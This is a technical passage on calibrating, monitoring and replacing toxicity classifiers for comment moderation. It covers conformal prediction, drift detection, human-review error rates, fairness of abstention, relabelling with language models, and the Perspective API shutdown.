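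A more general version gives each comment a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. This percentage is called the coverage, though in selective prediction coverage means the share of comments the classifier decides. With two labels, the set is usually "toxic", "non-toxic" or both, and it seems natural to have people review the comments that get both.

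Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, warn against using conformal sets to select reliable predictions. They point out that a method can reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of cases the correct single label, 10% a wrong single label and 10% both labels. It can also reach 90% by giving 90% of cases both labels and the other 10% a wrong single label, so that every decision the classifier makes on its own is wrong. Real classifiers are rarely that bad, but the coverage guarantee doesn't rule it out. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend the selective-accuracy method above instead.

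### How a new source breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration comments and the new comments are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of what we observe. This holds when both sets are independent random draws from one source, but not when one set comes from Wikipedia and the other from news sites.

Suppose the threshold from 999 harmless Wikipedia comments is 0.30. If 20% of the harmless comments on a news site score above 0.30 because they discuss crime and religion, the rule flags twice the promised 10%. Collecting more Wikipedia comments would make the threshold more precise for Wikipedia but would not correct it for the news site.

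The flagging rule still works if only the base rate of toxic comments changes (pure label shift), because it was calibrated only on non-toxic comments, whose scores stay the same. The version with label sets can fail. For example, if the sets contain the correct label for 95% of non-toxic comments but only 45% of toxic ones, overall coverage is 90% at a base rate of 9.6% but falls to 80% at a base rate of 30%.

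Mehrtens and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in networks they trained to find tumors in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage met its target on images from those clinics, but fell short on images from two other clinics and when they changed the proportion of tumor images. Calibrating again on 1,000 labeled images from the new clinics restored coverage there.

Several repairs exist, and each needs information that a site may not have.

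| Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Calibrate again on the new source | Labeled comments from every new source |
| Calibrate each class separately | Enough toxic comments, and no change in the mix of texts within each class |
| Reweight the old comments to resemble the new ones | The relative frequency of each kind of comment in the two sources, and no change in how people would label a given text |
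| Give recent comments more weight | A steady supply of new labels, and slow change |

Calibrating each class separately protects against a change in the base rate and prevents a common class from hiding poor coverage of a rare one. In another of Mehrtens and colleagues' tests, coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for melanomas. But at a base rate of 2.5%, a team would have to label about 20,000 random comments to find 500 toxic ones to calibrate the toxic class separately.

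Reweighting makes the threshold less stable. If nearly all the weight falls on 100 of 1,000 calibration comments, the threshold is about as unreliable as one calculated from 100 comments.

For gradual change, Angelopoulos and Bates give a limit on the loss of coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ

Here α is the chosen error rate, wᵢ is the weight of calibration comment i, and εᵢ measures how much the source has changed since that comment, from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common). If εᵢ is 0.05 for every comment and the weights add up to 1, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. Nobody knows the εᵢ in practice, so the formula is a reason to use recent data, but it can't be used to calculate a guarantee for a particular site. In a test on temperature forecasts, a method that used only recent observations recovered quickly from a sudden change, although no formal guarantee applied.

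### Sending disputed comments to people

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* uses conformal prediction to select two kinds of comments for review: those the classifier can't decide and those people are likely to dispute. If a is the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, its disagreement is:

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

Disagreement is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. The "Brilliant edit, genius" comment has a rater fraction of 0.6, so its disagreement is 0.8. A version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, predicts both toxicity and disagreement. Conformal prediction turns the toxicity prediction into a set of labels and the disagreement prediction into an interval. A moderator receives the comment if the set contains both labels or if the upper end of the interval exceeds a limit the moderators choose.

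Suppose the model predicts a disagreement of 0.5 with a margin of 0.32 either way. The interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82, so the comment goes to review if the limit is 0.8.

The researchers kept only Civil Comments with at least ten raters, because disagreement is hard to measure with fewer. This left about 388,000 comments, 38.5% of them toxic, compared with 7.9% in the full dataset. The label sets came very close to the 90% coverage target in every version.

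Learning to predict disagreement improved the toxicity predictions only slightly, raising F1 from 71.6% to between 71.9% and 72.5%, depending on the version. With the standard conformal method, the original classifier would have misclassified 40.8% of the comments that received both labels. With the added task, this share was between 40.8% and 42.0%.

Predicting which comments people would dispute proved difficult. Many intervals were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. In one typical setup, finding 85% of the comments with disagreement above the limit also meant flagging 56% of the comments below it, which would overwhelm most moderation teams. The largest gain came from a version that sorted disagreement into 20 ranges. To find 95% of the disputed comments, it flagged 43% of the others, compared with 79% for two separate models. But its intervals contained the true disagreement only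 79% of the time, short of the 90% target.

All the test comments came from the same source as the calibration comments, so the results don't show whether the intervals would be reliable on another site. The researchers note that they have not tested the framework where toxic comments are rare. Since the most disputed comments aren't necessarily the most harmful to leave to software, a site with few moderators may do better with the cost rule.

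### Reviewers make mistakes too

The cost rule so far assumes perfect reviewers. If a reviewer decides wrongly with probability e, whichever way the comment should go, a review has an expected cost of:

C_h + e × [C_fn × p + C_fp × (1 − p)]

With the costs used above, the review range shrinks quickly:

| Reviewer's error rate | Leave up | Review | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
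| 10% | Below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| 20% | Below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.36 | Above 0.36 |
| 30% | Below 0.25 | None | Above 0.25 |

Moderators' true error rates are hard to find, but some evidence shows how often they disagree. *Venire* (2024), which presents a review tool for online communities, describes two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums judged the same comments. They disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and 13% of 134 in the other. If any two moderators would differ at these rates, each comment has a correct answer, and moderators make mistakes independently, then their error rates are roughly 13% and 7%. The rates would probably be higher in a queue of the most doubtful comments.

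Moderation logs show a similar pattern. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators took contradictory actions in about one in seven cases. Automated moderators were involved in 46% of these disputes, and people usually reversed the bots' actions, often to restore something a bot had removed. When one person reversed another's decision, the person reversing it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. This is consistent with the idea that experience reduces errors, but senior moderators aren't always right.

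Having three people vote reduces random mistakes. If each person independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But the vote costs three times as much as a single review. In the running example that is 0.9 per comment, more than the 0.75 that a perfect review could save. Using panels selectively makes more sense. Venire predicts which comments moderators would disagree about and recommends those for a panel. The moderators who tried it found the recommendations helpful. A panel can't fix mistakes its members share, such as misreading the slang of a group that none of them belongs to.

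A second review may help less than its designers expect. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring moderation errors from existing records, describes a study by Ames and colleagues of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review, and the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back. Legal decisions differ from comment moderation, but the random selection makes this stronger evidence than a comparison without it. A site could run a similar test by giving a random sample of decided comments to other moderators without showing them the first decision. Counting users' complaints is a poor substitute because many people never appeal a wrongful removal.

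Moderators' error rate may also depend on how many comments are in the queue. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research showing that human moderation isn't always neutral and that heavy workloads can lead moderators to rely on biased shortcuts. Adding comments to a full queue could therefore worsen decisions about every comment in it.

Another open question is whether moderators should see the classifier's uncertainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people checked an AI system's answers more often when it expressed uncertainty, and relied less on its wrong suggestions. But the participants were general users of AI systems, and moderators who make hundreds of decisions a day might learn to ignore the warnings or stop checking comments that the classifier marks as certain. A site could test this by hiding the uncertainty scores for a random half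 of the queue and comparing moderators' error rates on the two halves.

### Does abstention treat groups equally?

Abstaining on uncertain comments can raise a classifier's average accuracy while barely improving its accuracy for some groups, or even lowering it. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of a group's 100 harmless comments right, but is very confident in most of its 40 mistakes because those comments contain an identity term. If it abstains on the 40 least certain comments, it might drop 30 correct decisions and 10 wrong ones. Its accuracy would then fall from 60% on all 100 comments to 50% on the remaining 60.

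Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets, including Civil Comments. They classified the comments with BERT and divided them into four groups by toxicity label and whether they mention Christianity. As the classifier abstained more often, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

The effect varied across the other datasets. When classifiers identified hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as they abstained more. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but chose them without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse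 for the worst group. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to scores from a single model.

They also prove that, if a group's confidence values follow a common type of symmetric distribution, abstention raises the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. This suggests reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding abstention. Group DRO, the training method that focuses on the group with the largest error, reduced this gap, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently with more abstention. The method requires group labels for the training comments.

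These results concern only the decisions that the classifier keeps. If accurate moderators decide the rest, abstention can't increase a group's total number of errors. It can still be unfair, because moderators would correct 10 of the group's 40 errors (25%) in the example above but might correct 80% of the errors in other groups. A site should therefore report, for each group, the share of comments that moderators review and the share of errors that remain after review.

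Conformal limits can hide the same problem, because a rule that flags 10% of harmless comments overall can flag a much larger share of those that mention a particular group. Calculating a separate threshold for each group fixes this, but it requires labeled comments that mention each group, and many comments mention more than one.

Training a classifier to be fairer can make its uncertainty score worse. Kuzmin and colleagues found that one bias-reduction method, which balances the groups in the training data, lowered accuracy on their biography task by only 0.9% but increased the area under the risk-coverage curve by more than 25%, which means the uncertainty score became much worse at separating errors from correct predictions. Letting the classifier abstain also changed how the methods compared on fairness. A team that retrains its classifier to reduce bias should therefore check again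 how well the uncertainty score ranks errors before using it to choose comments for review.

Uneven abstention can be deliberate. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. On a site that holds uncertain comments until a moderator approves them, this could delay one group's comments without wrongly removing any of them. Rabanser's defense combines a calibration audit with cryptographic proof that the operator is running the audited model.

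## Watching for shift after release and updating the classifier

A test before release covers only the comments available at the time. Comments change afterward, and the classifier can change too if an outside company runs it. Software can monitor some of these changes, but counting missed abuse requires labeling comments that the classifier left up.

### Monitoring without labels

A site can compare new comments with old ones using only their text and scores. For the text, it can count short sequences of characters in both batches and calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. If P and Q are the old and new shares of each sequence and M is the average of the two, the distance is:

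distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

This measure is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the batches have no sequences in common. The site can also use the classifier's scores to track their mean, the share of comments flagged and the mean entropy, which rises when more scores are near 0.5.

All of these can miss a new insult. Suppose a site gets 10,000 comments a day, 250 of them toxic, and its classifier catches 200 of those and wrongly flags 488 harmless ones. One day users post 100 extra comments that use "lampfish" as an insult, and each scores 0.03. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.57, because the classifier now catches 200 of 350 toxic comments. But the share of comments flagged only falls from 6.9% to 6.8%. Mean entropy hardly changes either, since the new comments are 1% of the total and a score of 0.03 has an entropy of just 0.19 bits.

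Monitors can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A football tournament could fill a news site with unfamiliar names and phrases without making the classifier less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes distribution shift detectors for such false alarms and instead tracks disagreement between models. That should help if the models disagree about the comments they get wrong, but not if they all give the lampfish comments the same low score.

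### How many labels reveal a fall in recall

Suppose a classifier's recall was 0.80 at release. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing a given fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a base rate of 2.5%, a standard approximation gives these sample sizes:

| Recall falls from 0.80 to | Toxic comments needed | Random comments to label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29 | About 1,150 |
| 0.70 | 109 | About 4,400 |
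| 0.75 | 418 | About 16,700 |

A small site can therefore notice a collapse in recall but not a slow decline, unless it combines labels from many weeks.

Stratified sampling reduces the labeling work. The team divides comments by score and labels more from the ranges where labels are most informative. The toxic counts below are invented, and a real team wouldn't know them in advance.

| Score | Comments | Toxic | Labeled in a random sample of 1,000 | Labeled in a stratified sample of 1,000 |
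|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 688 | 200 | 69 | 140 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 350 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,312 | 10 | 831 | 510 |

The standard error of the recall estimate is about 0.080 for the random sample and 0.057 for the stratified one. A random sample would need about 2,000 labels to be as precise.

Each labeled comment must be weighted by the number of comments it represents, which is 4.9 in the top range, 2.9 in the middle and 16.3 in the bottom. If people find 41, 14 and 1 toxic comments in the three ranges, the estimated totals are 201, 40 and 16, and recall is 201/257, or 0.78. One more toxic comment in the bottom range would lower the estimate to 0.74.

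The savings are smaller when most of the missed abuse has very low scores. In the lampfish example, the same stratified sample would save only about 14% of the labels. The team still needs to label comments in the bottom range, because otherwise it would never find the lampfish comments. The moderators' ordinary queue can't supply these labels, since it contains few comments with such low scores.

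The chance of selecting a comment can also vary continuously with its score. Yue and Vance do this in Threadsafe, which measures how toxicity varies with a comment's place in a conversation. Because each comment's chance of selection is known, the estimates of these trends are unbiased even if the scores are bad. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's confidence intervals were 0.75 times as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. The uniform method would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match that width.

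Repeated checks create another problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Their method also uses a second model, such as a language model, to label comments that people haven't read, and then corrects that model's mistakes:

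estimated error = error on unread comments by the model's labels + (error by human labels − error by the model's labels, on comments people read)

Suppose the language model's labels imply that the classifier gets 6% of unread comments wrong. On 500 comments that people also labeled, the model's labels imply an error rate of 5%, but the human labels show 8%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (8% − 5%), or 9%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the language model is, though a less accurate model makes it less precise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that methods without human labels need assumptions about the classifier's calibration, which are hard to check.

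The method raises an alarm when the average error since release is clearly above the original error plus a tolerance. This average reacts slowly: if the error rate is 4% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 10%, the average is only 5.2% ten weeks later. The tests covered images, language models and telecommunications, so the method's speed on comments is unknown. A moderation team could count only missed toxic comments as errors.

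### DriftGuard

Xin and colleagues developed DriftGuard, which runs several monitors and triggers an update to the classifier if any one of them exceeds its threshold. They tested it with DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT. In one test, the classifier was trained on earlier Civil Comments and then classified 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, it was trained on 12,000 Jigsaw comments and classified 3,000 texts from DynaHate, whose writers were trying to fool a classifier.

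The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between old and new data, and the change in every other quantity. "Missed abuse" is the share of all comments that are toxic but not flagged.

| Monitor | Needs labels? | Threshold | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Mean entropy | No | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Mean toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
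| Share flagged | No | — | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | +0.033 (alarm) | — |
| Mean identity-attack rating | Yes | 0.01 | +0.031 (alarm) | — |
| Missed abuse | Yes | 0.005 | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

On the later Civil Comments, none of the monitors that work without labels raised an alarm; only those using data from human raters did. The classifier was missing more abuse without becoming less certain or flagging fewer comments. Xin and colleagues conclude that a site shouldn't rely on text statistics alone. Their results show that mean entropy and mean score can also miss a rise in undetected abuse. For live use they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they didn't test these.

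On DynaHate, three label-free monitors raised an alarm, although the text distance stayed just below its threshold. The large rise in missed abuse has two causes, because:

missed abuse = toxic share × (1 − recall)

About 55% of the DynaHate texts are toxic. If recall on the Jigsaw comments was at the 0.85 target, about 19% of those comments were toxic. The larger toxic share would then explain roughly 0.054 of the 0.131 rise, and lower recall would explain the rest.

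The thresholds also wouldn't suit an ordinary site. Half of the later Civil Comments in the test were toxic, so a rise of 0.005 in missed abuse corresponds to a one-point fall in recall. If 2.5% of comments were toxic, recall would have to fall by 20 points to trigger the alarm. Even with no real change, missed abuse would appear to rise by more than 0.005 about 13% of the time if the old and new batches each had 6,500 comments. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as settings for the experiment rather than general constants.

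### What DriftGuard's updates achieved

After an alarm, DriftGuard selects 800 recent examples for further training. The target mix is 35% toxic texts with the lowest scores, 25% identity-related toxic texts the classifier is likely to miss, 25% harmless texts with the highest scores, and 15% texts with scores near 0.5. The comparison method trains on 800 random examples, half of them toxic. Both use LoRA, which leaves most of the network's weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

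Choosing "toxic texts with the lowest scores" requires knowing which texts are toxic. For DynaHate, DriftGuard used 3,000 labeled texts, half to set the threshold and half to select the 800 examples. A site copying the method would have to pay for all 3,000 labels.

The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column, calculated from recall and missed abuse, should be the same for all methods on a dataset because they are tested on the same texts.

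| Data and method | Macro F1 | Recall | Missed abuse | Accuracy | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, no update | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.077 | 0.815 | 50% |
| Civil Comments, random examples | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.824 | 33% |
| Civil Comments, selected examples | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.061 | 0.833 | 50% |
| DynaHate, no update | 0.533 | 0.711 | 0.159 | 0.557 | 55% |
| DynaHate, random examples | 0.526 | 0.817 | 0.079 | 0.586 | 43% |
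| DynaHate, selected examples | 0.534 | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.601 | 55% |

The figures for random examples are inconsistent with the others, so the comparison between the two ways of choosing examples is unreliable. If the missed-abuse figure for Civil Comments is right and half the comments are toxic, recall with random examples was 0.90, higher than with selected ones. If the recall figure is right instead, missed abuse was 0.075, only slightly lower than with no update.

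The comparison with no update is more reliable. On Civil Comments, recall rose by about three points while the share of harmless comments flagged stayed near 21%, a modest improvement. On DynaHate, recall rose by 14 points, but the figures imply that the share of harmless texts flagged also rose, from 63% to 71%. Macro F1 stayed near 0.53. The updated classifier flagged 79% of all texts and was only about five points more accurate than flagging everything.

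Part of the DynaHate gain comes from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifier's threshold on DynaHate texts, aiming for a recall of 0.85, but left the old classifier at its Jigsaw threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the old classifier's threshold would also have given a recall of 0.85, with a false positive rate of about 80%. The update probably also improved the ranking, raising the AUROC from roughly 0.56 to 0.64, but both values are poor. A team should include the old classifier with a new threshold in this comparison, because changing a threshold needs no training. It should also run the updated classifier on the original test set, to check that training on the new abuse hasn't made it worse at detecting the kinds it was first trained on.

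### Training on machine labels and human labels

Labeling is the main expense of an update, so it would help if a classifier could learn from new, unlabeled comments. In *Self-Train, Then Buy* (November 2026), Shubeli and colleagues tested this on all six ordered pairs of Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. For each pair, they trained BERT on one dataset and adapted it to the other, using a pool of 2,671 to 5,000 texts with their labels hidden.

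In self-training, BERT labeled the pool, then trained on its own labels that had a confidence of at least 0.85, repeating the process up to six times. In another version, BERT trained on the confident labels of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model. LLaMA's score was the average over ten differently worded prompts. A site could also use LLaMA directly, but it costs much more to run than BERT. The table gives AUROC on the new dataset.

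| Trained on → adapted to | BERT, no adaptation | BERT, own labels | LLaMA directly | BERT, LLaMA's labels | Best with 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.899 |
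| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

Self-training made BERT worse on three pairs and better on one. It changed nothing on the two pairs where BERT had been trained on HatEval, because no text in the pool reached a confidence of 0.85. Yet BERT ranked those texts about as well as it did in the other pairs. BERT's confidence on new data was therefore a poor indicator of how well it performed. Where it was confident, many of its labels must have been wrong, and training on them reinforced the mistakes.

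A separate model can break this cycle because it makes different mistakes. When BERT kept only its own labels for texts on which it and LLaMA gave similar probabilities, mean AUROC rose to 0.778. LLaMA's own labels worked better still, although 7% of its confident labels were wrong on Davidson, 24% on HatEval and 35% on HateXplain. Nearly all the HateXplain errors were harmless posts that LLaMA labeled hateful. Several prompts covered "offensive or hateful" language, while the dataset's labels required a majority for hate speech, so a difference in definition may explain some of these errors.

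The quality of the labeling model matters. OLMo-1B, a much smaller model, got 41% of its confident labels wrong, compared with 22% for LLaMA. With 200 human labels, adding OLMo-1B's labels raised AUROC by 0.032, but with 2,000 it no longer helped. A team should therefore check the labeling model against a few hundred human labels before training on its output.

### Which comments should people label?

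Shubeli and colleagues then added human labels in batches of 200 and compared ways of choosing the texts. All rows except the first and last also use LLaMA's confident labels. The disagreement row shows the better of two measures for each pair.

| How people's texts were chosen | 200 labels | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without machine labels | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
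| At random | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| BERT most uncertain | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| LLaMA most uncertain | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| BERT and LLaMA disagree most | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.906 |
| Best variant for each pair | 0.869 | 0.894 | 0.914 |

The 0.914 figure is too optimistic because Shubeli and colleagues, as they acknowledge, picked the best variant for each pair after seeing the test results. The best single rule reached 0.906, only 0.007 above random choice. With 200 labels, adding LLaMA's labels raised AUROC by 0.100, while the choice of texts changed it by less than 0.01.

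The averages hide differences between datasets. On HateXplain, BERT overtook LLaMA after 800 human labels when the texts chosen for labeling were those LLaMA was most uncertain about, compared with 1,200 or 1,600 when they were chosen at random. When they were the texts BERT was most uncertain about, BERT did not overtake LLaMA within 2,000 labels and ended slightly worse than with random choice. BERT's uncertainty may have been a poor guide to what it had yet to learn, or it may have led to the selection of posts on which people disagree, where one more label adds little information. LLaMA was wrong on 40% of the texts chosen because the two models disagreed, compared with 26% of those chosen at random. Choosing texts by disagreement helped on HatEval but hurt on one of the HateXplain pairs.

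These budgets would not be enough for an ordinary comment stream. In the test sets, 41% to 53% of the texts are hateful, so 2,000 randomly chosen texts would include at least 800 hateful ones. At a base rate of 2.5%, they would include about 50. Choosing texts by score would probably matter more in an ordinary stream than in this experiment, because it would help find enough toxic examples.

An updated classifier can also fit its training sample too closely. On HatEval's official test set, where annotators treated some hashtags and terms differently than in the training data, the one hybrid variant tested reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.68 after training on 2,000 human labels. LLaMA reached 0.76 without training on those labels. A site should therefore test an update on comments posted after its training comments, and keep some randomly chosen labeled comments out of training.

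### When the classifier changes without notice

The scores can also change while the comments stay the same, as happened with Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw retrained it without offering numbered versions that users could choose between, and announced only some of the changes.

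*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, which its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and split into prompts and continuations. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in the original scores to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

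The number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to 5,228. The creators had chosen the sentences by their old scores, which exaggerates the drop somewhat, because texts picked for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores from a different model. But a site that removed everything above 0.75 could still have seen its removals fall sharply even if its users' behavior hadn't changed.

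The retraining also changed research results. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models wrote toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. Twenty-four models changed rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

A fixed control set reveals such changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks like HELM rescore the same texts whenever they add a model. A site could similarly rescore the same 1,000 comments every day. Since the texts never change, any lasting change in their scores comes from the classifier. If only the scores of new comments change, the cause is the users. When the classifier is a language model, the comparison needs some tolerance because the model's answers can vary between runs. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku label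 the same comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of its decisions changed.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. The company stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help moving to another service.

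Many researchers depended on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 18 of which were critiques. Of the other 223, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter training data. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

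A site can't learn from those scores how a replacement would change its own moderation. A site that still has access should score a large random sample of its recent comments before the end of December and save the results with the date. It should also save the full text of each comment, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters and a replacement may score more.

### What to test again when replacing a classifier

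A replacement classifier can perform very differently from the original on the same comments. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared detectors on comments about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women.

| Detector | Recall, Reddit | Precision, Reddit | Accuracy, Reddit | Recall, Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
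| Detector using DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Switching from Perspective to OpenAI's service would have raised accuracy on Reddit comments by two percentage points, but it would also have raised the share of toxic comments missed from 61% to 94%. These results come from one community, so they don't show which service is better in general.

Comparing the old and new classifiers takes the fewest labels if the team runs both on the same comments and labels only those on which they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the comment doesn't affect the difference in their number of errors. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 comments, and people label a random 300 of these. If the new classifier is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new one makes about 120 fewer errors in the 10,000 comments. To estimate either classifier's recall, the team also needs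 labels for comments on which they agree.

The old classifier's threshold will rarely suit the new one's scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a set that was half toxic. If only the base rate differed, a score of 0.80 would mean a 9% chance of toxicity on a site where 2.5% of comments are toxic. Another classifier's 0.80 could mean a different probability. Claude Haiku, asked simply whether comments were toxic, flagged 22% of the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, while the raters called 7.6% toxic. The team also has to recalculate the calibration curve, the limits for human review and the monitors' alarm levels, because they all depend on the scores. It should also check whether the new uncertainty score reliably ranks errors above correct predictions.

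Average results can hide a new bias. Yue and Vance found that language models tend to mistake the word "you" for hostility. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

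People say "you" more often when they reply to someone, so this bias affects replies more than first comments. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the raters' labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A site that made the switch could conclude that its discussions were becoming more toxic as they continued, and hide harmless replies. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to made the distortion larger. The team should therefore compare false positive rates between first comments and replies, and between comments with different numbers of "you", as well as between identity groups.

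These tests all become invalid if the replacement classifier also changes without notice. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a single name and may change the model without changing the name. They recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. If the classifier is a language model, the team also needs to record the prompt.
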